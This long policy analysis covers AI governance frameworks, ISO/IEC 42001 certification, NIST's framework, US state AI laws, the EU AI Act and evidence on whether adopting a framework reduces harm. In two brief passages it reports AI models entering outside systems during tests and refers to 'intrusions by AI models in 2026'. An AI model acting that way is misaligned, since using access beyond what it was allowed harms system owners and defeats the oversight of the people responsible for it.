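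The statement of applicability shows that the vendor left out control A.8.3, a way for outsiders to report harm, because it reasoned that a wrong answer about library hours harms nobody. That is defensible for the chatbot, but a student whom the essay marker wrongly accuses of copying would need a way to report it. The university now knows that the vendor may have no reporting channel to extend to its other products.

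The latest audit report lists one minor failure. Some training records were out of date, and the vendor has since corrected them. A buyer should find this report more reassuring than a refusal to share it. The certifier owns the report and must keep its client's information confidential, so the university has to get the report from the vendor, or from the certifier with the vendor's consent.

The vendor also assures the university that all ten products go through the same checks. The university can test this by asking for the essay marker's impact assessment. If the vendor sends it the next day and it is dated last year, the vendor is probably telling the truth, but if the vendor needs six weeks, it is probably writing the assessment only because the university asked.

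Finally, the test results cover 2,000 essays, nearly all by native English speakers, but a third of the university's students are not native speakers. The university would have needed to ask for these results even if the certificate had covered the essay marker, because an auditor can accept the vendor's testing process without deciding whether the test sample suits this university.

#### Checking without the vendor's help

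Public registers are of little use for checking the vendor's answers. Tesseract Academy searched the UKAS register in 2026 and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. It also found that IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, does not let users list certificates by certifier. A buyer who finds no record in either should ask the certifier before accusing anyone of dishonesty. The certifier must confirm a client's name, scope and location on request, except in unusual cases such as a security risk.

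### Is the outside check good enough?

Supporters of certification argue, with good reason, that a certified company has had to show its records to outsiders who could have turned it down. CEPA calls the certificate AI's "first global trust mark" and quotes a representative of Synthesia, a London video company, who says standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks. Matt Gantley, chief executive of UKAS, expects accredited certification to play "an essential role in strengthening confidence". UKAS has an interest in promoting certification, but an outside audit is still better evidence than a press release.

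Critics object that auditors attest to a process and not to the AI. Certifiers can reply that an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 must establish whether the management system is effective and whether the company has met its objectives for that system. This goes beyond checking paperwork, although the company still writes the objectives. After its pilot, Canada's accreditor concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that companies in riskier settings should combine it with schemes for their own sector that have criteria an auditor can test. Sartoretto compares these to food safety schemes. The critics are therefore largely right about high-risk uses. Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year when its models began entering outside systems during tests.

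The complaint about scope is easier to answer, at least for buyers. The certificate must identify its scope without being misleading, so a buyer who reads it can see what the company left out. But many people affected by AI are not buyers. The student in the example never receives the certificate and may see only a line about it on a website. Companies could fix much of this problem by printing the scope next to the claim, as AWS did when it named its four services.

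The hardest problem is the conflict of interest that payment can create. The rules bar auditors from making the final certification decision and bar certifiers from selling advice to the companies they certify. Other firms may sell that advice. KPMG, for example, helps clients get certified and was itself audited by Schellman, which the rules allow. An accreditor can also withdraw its approval from a lax certifier.

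These safeguards work better against corruption than against an auditor's ordinary wish to keep a client, which can lead to the rubber-stamping that Brundage and colleagues warn about. When a company reports an audit with no findings, as AWS did, customers cannot tell whether the system is well run or the auditor was undemanding.

Certifiers could make this easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they turn down and how many major failures they find. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they must publish their process for refusing certification, but not how often they refuse it.

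Aventra's press release tells clients that its certificate lets them "entirely bypass" months-long supplier reviews. An accredited certificate that covers the product might justify skipping most of the questionnaire for a tool that captions lectures. But if a university skipped its review of the essay-marking tool, its students would have to discover the errors themselves.

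## How laws and regulators treat companies that follow a framework

When a court or regulator decides whether a company broke the law, a voluntary framework can affect the decision in four ways. A statute may give companies that follow the framework a defence, or it may require companies to publish how they use such frameworks. A judge or regulator may accept following the framework as evidence of reasonable care. A company that falsely claims to follow a framework may be breaking the law against deception.

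Only legislators can create a legal defence for companies that follow a framework or a duty to publish one, but courts and regulators can weigh evidence of care and punish false claims under laws much older than AI.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What a framework does for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed before it took effect | Would have supported a defence against the attorney general |
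| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Nothing directly |
| Texas's HB 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Supports a defence if the company finds its own violation in an internal review |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, say how it uses recognised standards, and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish their safety protocols |
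| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Only harmonised European standards give a presumption of compliance |

### The precedent from cybersecurity

NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework is also voluntary, and companies soon wanted to know how much legal protection it gave them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was the one to ask because it enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC had already used Section 5 against dozens of companies with poor data security.

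In a 2016 post on its business blog, the FTC said that the framework was consistent with its own approach, but that a company could not really "comply" with a document that had no specific requirements. The FTC would still ask whether the company's security was reasonable, given its size, the data it held and the cost of better protection. A company that had used the framework would have better records to support its case, but it could still lose.

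American courts have long treated common practice in much the same way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could use NIST's framework to show that it took recognised precautions, and the person it harmed could argue that those precautions were not enough.

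A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or one of several other standards. It was the model for giving a NIST document legal force without requiring anyone to follow it.

The FTC has also punished false claims about voluntary schemes. Under Privacy Shield and the older Safe Harbor programme, US companies could declare that they met certain principles when handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought cases against dozens of companies that claimed to belong but had never finished joining or had let their membership lapse. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, paid $200,000 after the FTC acted against it in 2014 for skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

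The FTC could apply the same law to claims about AI frameworks, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work largely concerned allegedly deceptive claims about what AI could do. In one case, the agency alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

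If a vendor advertised an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it did not hold, the deception would be easy to prove, because the certifier could confirm that the claim was false. It would be much harder to prove that a company was not "aligned with NIST", since the NIST framework sets no minimum requirements. The law of deception therefore gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague, even though their customers need specific ones.

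### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado passed the first broad US law on AI, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), in May 2024 and made both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 central to it. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

Under the act, an employer using the applicant-ranking software from the ISO/IEC 42001 example would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination by the software. It would have needed a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment, and notices and appeals for applicants. If it discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

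The programme had to be reasonable given NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the employer's size, its AI systems and the data they processed. The frameworks therefore helped determine whether an employer had met a legal duty, though a small employer could do less than a large one. Some employers with fewer than 50 staff did not need a programme.

An employer that did everything the act required would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

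The act also gave companies that had broken it an affirmative defence. To use it, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework.

The defence joined the two documents with "and", so a company had to comply with both unless it relied on an equivalent. This was more demanding than the requirement for the risk programme, which could use either document as a reference. The act did not mention certificates, so an employer could presumably have proved compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 from its own records. It is less clear how anyone would have proved compliance with the NIST framework, because it lets users choose which parts to follow.

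The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* calls the presumption and the defence "strong safe harbors", a description that fits the presumption better. An employer that learned of its discrimination from a newspaper could not have used the defence, however good its documentation. Even a successful defence would have protected the employer only against the attorney general, and a rejected applicant could still have sued under other laws.

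#### The delay, the lawsuit and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He then formed a working group to revise it. In August 2025 legislators delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

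President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's AI act as "excessive State regulation" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act. xAI argued that the act was too vague and violated free speech by requiring AI outputs that matched Colorado's views (Chambers, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026).

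The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the act denied equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspended enforcement.

Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). LexBlog attributes the changes mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the federal campaign partly explains the speed of the last two weeks. That seems right, since Polis had asked for revisions 19 months before the executive order. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026)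 that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

The new act has no general duty of care, no required risk programme and no impact assessments. It also drops the defence for companies that follow NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company instead gets 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure period is the same whether or not the company has a risk programme, and the right to it expires at the start of 2030.

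### What the old compliance work is still worth

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado employer must tell applicants that it uses software to help decide whom to hire. If the employer rejects someone and the software materially influenced the decision, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The applicant may correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The developer must give the employer documentation on the software's intended uses, training data, limits and risks. Both companies must keep records for three years.

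An employer that spent 2025 preparing for the old act can reuse much of its work.

| Work done for the 2024 act | Its use under the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Inventory of high-risk AI | A starting point, though the new act covers some simpler software and excludes some AI |
| Impact assessments | No longer required, but they record much of what notices and explanations need |
| Tests for discrimination | Evidence if a rejected applicant sues under anti-discrimination law |
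| Notices and appeals | Reusable after changes to their content and deadlines |
| Proof of compliance with NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | No defence under the new act |

The tests may be the most valuable item. The new act allocates fault between developers and deployers when someone brings a discrimination claim under existing state law, and it voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Goodwin argues that this will push companies towards the governance measures that legislators removed, because companies will want to show reasonable care. The argument is plausible, though Goodwin advises on governance and so has an interest in the conclusion. But careful records won't always protect an employer, which can sometimes be liable for a practice that hurts older applicants even if it was careful and meant no harm.

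The lender from the NIST example also has to recheck whether the law applies to it, because Goodwin notes that the new act drops the old exemption for banks. Davis Wright Tremaine lists tools that only summarise or organise information for human review among the exclusions. The lender's assistant mostly does that, but it also flags anything that looks wrong, and a flag could easily influence a decision.

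The attorney general's draft rules of 11 August 2026 would help to settle such cases. They contain two alternative tests of whether software "materially influences" a decision (Byte Back, 2026). One depends on whether the person deciding saw the primary evidence or only the software's output. If the lender's underwriters stopped opening payslips because the summaries were usually right, the lender would be more likely to fall under the act, and its old evidence on whether underwriters trust the assistant too much would have legal value.

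The draft rules would also bar an employer from telling a rejected applicant merely that the decision followed "internal standards or policies". A reviewer who reconsiders the decision could not use automated decision software. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October, and the office must adopt rules before January. Byte Back warns that the act applies from 1 January even if the rules are late.

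Enforcement may take longer to start because the April court order also covers the replacement act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated that xAI had to make that request by 11 June 2026, but McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) and Chambers put the deadline within 28 days of the final rules. Under the later deadline, the court would rule in 2027 at the earliest if the rules arrive close to when they are due.

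The case may also end without a ruling, because many of xAI's claims are moot now that the discrimination duties are gone, according to the National Law Review. Until the court rules or lifts its order, companies in Colorado could have duties that the attorney general cannot enforce.

### The Texas defence

Texas kept the kind of defence that Colorado dropped, but in a much narrower law. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain deliberate abuses, such as building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. Software that accidentally marks down older applicants would therefore probably not violate the Texas law, though it was a central concern of Colorado's 2024 act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive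 AI Bill* describes the two laws as too different for the Texas one to be called a copycat.

Only the attorney general can sue. After receiving a complaint through the office's website, the attorney general may demand that the company describe the AI system, its data, its known limits, how its performance is measured and how it is monitored after launch. A company that keeps a file like the one the lender kept for NIST's framework could use it to meet most of this demand.

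If the attorney general decides that the company broke the law, the company gets written notice and has 60 days to cure the violation, send a statement with supporting documents, and change its policies where necessary to prevent a repeat. If it does all this in time, the attorney general cannot sue.

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable but not cured, or a breach of the company's statement that it had cured one | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
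| Impossible to cure | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

A state agency that licenses the company may add a penalty of up to $100,000 or revoke the licence, but only after the company has been found in violation and the attorney general has recommended action.

The defence applies if the company discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes there has been one, through testing, or by following guidelines from a state agency. None of these requires the company to follow a framework. The defence also applies if the company discovers a violation through an internal review, but only if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

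A company therefore needs the profile only if its own reviewers find the problem. If a red team finds it, the company can use the defence even if it has never used a NIST document. The act also presumes that every company used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework, although none of the act's prohibitions is about a lack of care.

#### A staffing agency in Houston

Suppose a staffing agency uses a chatbot, built on a large language model, to interview applicants for warehouse jobs. A branch manager adds an instruction to put anyone who mentions grandchildren or retirement on a waiting list that nobody reads. Over three months, the chatbot puts 40 applicants on that list.

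The agency reviews all of its chatbot's instructions every quarter. In April the reviewer finds the manager's addition, and the agency deletes it. By then, one applicant has complained to the attorney general, who investigates and sends a notice of violation in June.

The agency's best option is to cure the violation by August. It could offer the 40 people interviews, stop branch managers from editing the chatbot's instructions, and send the attorney general proof of both. But the act doesn't define a cure. If the warehouse jobs have gone to other people, the attorney general could argue that it is too late to cure the violation.

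If the attorney general sues, the agency can raise the defence by presenting the April review and trying to prove that it substantially complied with the profile. Its evidence might include a register of its AI systems, test results and the rule that requires quarterly reviews. The vendor that built the chatbot has an easier defence, because a company is not liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

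The attorney general might respond that the agency had carried out only 130 of the profile's 212 suggested actions and had never compared results by age. The act does not define how much compliance is "substantial", and NIST set no minimum. It would make more sense for a judge to ask whether the agency had taken the actions relevant to this violation than to count how many it had taken. The missing comparison by age would then hurt the agency more than any number of missing actions on watermarks.

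The act has two other gaps that could matter even more. It bans intentional discrimination, and the manager plainly intended it, but the act has no rule for deciding when an employee's intention counts as the company's. It also doesn't define what counts as one violation. The agency would owe at most $12,000 if the court found one curable violation, but between $3.2 million and $8 million if it found 40 that the agency could no longer cure.

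The Texas defence also does not explicitly require the problem to be fixed. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company had to discover the violation and cure it. Read literally, the Texas defence could protect an agency whose reviewer found the instruction in April and left it in place until the attorney general wrote in June. A court might well reject that reading.

#### If NIST changes the profile

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change what counts as a defence without a vote by the state legislature. NIST is revising the main framework, and a new profile could follow.

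If NIST published a new profile in July, the staffing agency would not know which version applied to it. The old version was current when the manager wrote the instruction and when the reviewer found the instruction, but the new one would be current at trial. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives companies a year to adapt to a revised framework, while the Texas act has no such period. The sensible reading is that a company should follow the version in force at the time of its conduct, but a careful company would save a dated copy and compare it with any new version.

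A revision could also make the defence easier to earn. If NIST removed the actions on bias, the agency could substantially comply without checking how the chatbot treats older people. If NIST withdrew the profile, companies could still rely on another recognised framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 would almost certainly qualify.

No public enforcement action appears to have tested any of these provisions. The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies are obeying the act. The act bans only intentional conduct, and a company that cures a violation within 60 days avoids a lawsuit, so the public may never hear about the violation.

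### California and New York turn a practice into a duty

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, including several that had promised in Seoul to do so voluntarily. It does not give companies a legal defence for following one. The law has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

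A large developer must publish a framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its security for model weights and its use of outside assessors. It must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, though it need not adopt any particular standard. An outsider could compare this description with the standards it cites.

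The biggest change is that the developer must follow the framework it publishes. It can still rewrite the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their voluntary frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

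SB 53 still lets developers choose their own thresholds, so it does not set a maximum level of risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Most of the intrusions by AI models in 2026 would probably not have met that test.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Mondaq suggests that the two laws could become a national standard in practice, which is reasonable because a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Its suggestion that the laws would apply whatever happens in litigation over federal pre-emption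 goes too far, because a court that found a state law pre-empted would stop the state from enforcing it.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses standards more formally. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. It can show compliance in any suitable way. But if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

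ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard as well as an international one, but the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act. A citation would be a poor fit because the standard concerns how an organisation runs itself, while the Act concerns whether each high-risk system is acceptable. Under the Act, training data must be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, so an authority could reject the 10 per cent limit on wrong dates that the hiring-software company's rival set for itself.

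The certificate still has some use, because many of the records behind it, such as data checks and failure logs, could go into the company's technical documentation. An authority would then judge those records against the law.

In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that match the Act's requirements. One of these, a quality management standard known in draft as prEN 18286, overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but covers the duties in the Act. It went out for public comment in October 2025. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was a main reason for delaying the Act.

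The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The main duties now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring-software company therefore has a year to prepare, and it would be unwise to assume that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate completes that work.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

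President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 sets out a plan to remove state AI laws that his administration dislikes. The order cannot cancel those laws by itself, because pre-emption must rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) describes a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and a proposal for national legislation that followed in March 2026. Tech Policy Press lists further instructions to the FTC and to the communications regulator, the FCC.

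The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement that applies the law of deception in a new way. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue AI companies that distort their systems' outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. Under this theory, a company might deceive consumers by altering accurate outputs to satisfy a state law.

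This could affect a company that follows NIST's advice on bias. If the hiring-software company repairs the program that lost the dates of career breaks, its rankings become more accurate, so it is hard to see any deception. If it instead raised one group's scores by a fixed amount and told nobody, it could face trouble under the FTC's theory, and perhaps under discrimination law too. The company could reduce that risk by recording and disclosing such changes.

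Steptoe points out that the statement is guidance, not a rule. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the agency lacks the authority to pre-empt state laws. EPIC has the stronger argument on the original Colorado act. That act directed companies to prevent discrimination and, as Tech Policy Press notes, did not expressly require them to embed ideological bias in their models.

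When the Texas governor signed the state's AI act in June 2025, he wrote in an attached statement that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding. Companies would lose little if federal law overrode the act, because its defence protects them only from liability under that act.

According to Tech Policy Press, Trump's order also called for a recommendation to Congress on legislation to pre-empt conflicting state AI laws. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, so companies should plan to comply with the state laws as they stand.

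### Should following a framework protect a company?

The first argument for safe harbours is that, without some protection, a company's lawyers may advise it not to look hard for discrimination in its software, because doing so creates evidence against it. This problem would have been acute under Colorado's 2024 act, which required a company to report any discrimination it found, but the act's defence gave companies a reason to look anyway.

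Safe harbours also reward companies that acted before the law required it, and they give small companies a clearer target than "reasonable care". Legislators can adopt them quickly because NIST and ISO have already drafted the frameworks.

The argument against a safe harbour is that it may protect a company for its paperwork while other people bear the harm. If records were enough for a defence, the second lender in the NIST example would owe nothing for approving loans on invented incomes, even though it raised its error limit after seeing its test results. A safe harbour also favours companies that can afford consultants.

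The force of the objection depends largely on what a company must prove besides following a framework. Colorado's 2024 defence addressed most of it, because the company had to find and fix the problem and carry the burden of proof, and its victims kept their rights under other laws. The Texas defence is weaker on the most important point because it does not expressly require the company to fix the problem.

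Legislators who want to keep the incentive could let compliance with a framework reduce a penalty instead of removing liability. The staffing agency would then pay less because its reviewer found the instruction, but it would still pay something for the three months the instruction went unnoticed. The 40 applicants would get nothing either way, because penalties under the Texas act go to the state and the act gives applicants no right to sue.

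## Evidence on whether following a framework changes what companies do

Colorado's original act and the Texas act both reward companies for following a framework, which makes sense only if those companies behave better than others. Testing this requires knowing how many companies adopt a framework, whether adopters then work differently, and whether the different work prevents harm. Researchers have counted adopters in more than one way. The most detailed study of how staff might use NIST's framework used a language model to simulate the staff. No published study appears to show that any AI framework reduces harm.

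### How many companies adopt a framework

The largest count comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. They collected public documents, such as annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on AI, from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model searched the documents for answers to a fixed set of questions and recorded only what they stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

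Only 13 per cent of the companies, or about 386, publicly align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. The share is 34 per cent in communications, 27 per cent in information technology and 3 per cent in energy. (One page gives the overall share as 28.7 per cent, but the sector figures are far too low for that.)

Of the companies that cite a framework, 53 per cent cite the EU's AI Act, which is a law. Many of them may simply be preparing to obey it, although nearly half operate outside the EU. NIST's framework is cited by 12 per cent (roughly 46 companies) and ISO/IEC standards on AI by 10 per cent (roughly 39), each less than 2 per cent of the whole sample. The "Other" category accounts for 43.6 per cent, and many companies in it refer to an internal or non-standard approach, so a company that says it follows a framework may mean its own.

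| What companies disclose | Share of all companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% | 1,190 |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% | 836 |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% | 460 |
| Alignment with a formal framework | 13% | 386 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
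| A human rights impact assessment | 7% | 210 |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% | 80 |

These figures measure what companies publish. The lender from the NIST example has a register, a signed error limit and a log of rehearsed shutdowns, but no reason to publish them. It would therefore count as a company with no evidence of a register, while a competitor with one sentence about NIST in its annual report would count as an adopter.

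Where a company disclosed nothing, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO recorded "insufficient information", and they warn that this does not prove inaction. Yet Thomson Reuters, in its own article about the report, wrote that 72 per cent of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", when the finding is that 72 per cent do not report any.

The sample also leans towards large companies, because the researchers ranked candidates by market value and number of employees. Small firms probably publish less and may also do less. Among the largest companies in the sample, 16.4 per cent reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6 per cent of the smallest.

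The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a 2025 survey of business leaders run with the consultancy McKinsey. Of those surveyed, 36 per cent said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33 per cent said the same of NIST's framework. The NIST figure is about 20 times the share of companies that cite the framework in public.

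Some of this gap must come from companies that use a framework quietly. But "influenced" is a low bar, since a manager who once used the four functions as headings for a policy could honestly say yes. The survey also left out China, and although it is the closest thing to a recent survey of actual use, it doesn't measure use directly. Evidence on the adoption of certification is also thin, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models. The share of large companies that seriously use NIST's framework is probably somewhere between 2 and 33 per cent.

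### What staff do with a framework

A company can adopt a framework without changing much of what it does. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked for the point where this happens by having the language model GPT-5.5 play employees of a consumer lender who had NIST's framework to work with.

The model played four roles: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the owner of the AI system. Each role dealt with two systems. One was a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was a "copilot", an assistant built on a large language model that helps underwriters with their work. For each system there were three hard cases:

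- a borderline rejection with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause or person responsible
- underwriters who had drifted from the intended way of working and relied on the system too much

The researchers generated five responses for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in all, and a language model scored every response against a fixed rubric.

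The researchers used two main measures. *Structural fit* is how well the framework's description of an AI system matches the way people use it. A response got full marks only if the system's purpose was clear, its actual use still matched that purpose, and the organisation was in a position to see and correct the risks. *Governance translatability* is whether work done under the framework reaches someone who can act on it and whether a decision comes back. The researchers scored four steps in this process and took the lowest score as the result, because an excellent risk report is of little use if it never reaches anyone who can stop the system.

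All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks for that role, and working out who was responsible for what. Only 57 were strong on translatability: all 30 for the top executive, 18 for the line executive, six for the middle manager and three for the system owner. The people closest to the system could describe the problem and draw up controls, but usually failed to connect these to a decision.

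Structural fit was full in all 60 responses about the scoring model, which has scores, thresholds and error rates for a control to act on, but in only 33 of the 60 about the copilot. In 22 of the 120 responses, 17 about the scoring model and five about the copilot, the scorer judged that the proposed work would plausibly reduce risk. All 22 had both strong translatability and full structural fit, but so did many of the other 98.

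The copilot did worst in cases where underwriters relied on it too much. Of the 20 responses in those cases, 16 got full credit for structural fit, so the problem was fairly easy to see, but none got full credit for reducing the risk. The lender in the NIST example recorded the same worry about its underwriters, but it might still not know how to address it.

These results don't show how real employees behave, and Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict that. A language model playing a middle manager has no bonus to lose, no boss to displease and no shortage of time. The researchers note that their simulated staff knew unusually well who did what in the organisation, so real staff might do worse. Real staff might also do better, since a real system owner can argue with an executive in person.

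The study's design also partly determines the result for roles. Executives have the authority to pause a system, so a model playing one can easily connect a problem to that authority. Because all 120 responses came from GPT-5.5, the paper's very small p-values reflect variation in that model's responses rather than differences among lenders. No human scored the responses for the main results.

A more basic problem is that every simulated employee had the framework. With no comparison group that faced the same cases without it, the study cannot show whether NIST's text helped. A bank could test this with real underwriters by introducing the framework in half its branches, chosen at random, planting 50 wrong incomes in the summaries at every branch, and comparing how many the two groups catch.

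Until someone does that, the simulation is most useful as a source of questions. For example, an auditor could ask a system owner what problem they last reported to their superiors and what changed as a result.

Evidence from real companies comes mostly from single cases. The best is OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, because the company had written the rule before following it required a sacrifice. Scores on the White House pledges, which averaged a little over half, show what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so they may have made some of those disclosures without the pledges.

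### Whether AI frameworks reduce harm

In the Stanford HAI survey, 25 per cent of companies said their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. But only 8 per cent of organisations reported any AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. More companies credit their policies with reducing incidents than had an incident in either year, so the 25 per cent is better read as a sign of companies' confidence in their policies.

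Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, come closest to studying harm directly. They searched reports on 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They looked for keywords suggesting the company had done what NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act or EU data protection law calls for. Signs of continuous monitoring appeared in only 9.4 per cent of incidents. A recall, suspension or shutdown appeared in 57.5 per cent, usually after the harm had occurred and outsiders had complained.

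Companies had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. By the researchers' measure, 87.5 per cent of these at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3 per cent of the incidents that outsiders discovered. The scoring method at least partly explains this gap. The way a company discovered an incident counted towards the monitoring score, so an incident that monitoring had caught was bound to score well.

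The study has other limits. News reports rarely describe a company's internal controls, so a missing keyword may only mean that a journalist didn't ask. Incidents from before January 2023 predate NIST's framework, so the companies involved could not have been following it. Above all, the sample includes only companies that had an incident, so Mumtaz and colleagues' data can't show whether monitoring makes a difference. If 9.4 per cent of companies without an incident also showed signs of monitoring, it would make no difference, but if the figure were 60 per cent, it might matter a great deal.

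To find out whether a framework reduces harm, a researcher would need a list of adopters and their adoption dates, a similar group of non-adopters, and a count of incidents in both groups. The count is the hardest to obtain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how frameworks define incidents and how organisations monitor and report them, so one company may count an event that another would not. Public databases depend largely on press reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but companies also used far more AI in 2025, and the database favours high-profile cases in English.

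### What older certificates achieved

Standards for safety and environmental management have existed for much longer than those for AI, and governments already count injuries and pollution, so these older standards are the best available guide to what certifying a management system can do.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 required processes and procedures, but it set no limit on injuries. The researchers obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers and compared them with official US injury data for individual workplaces.

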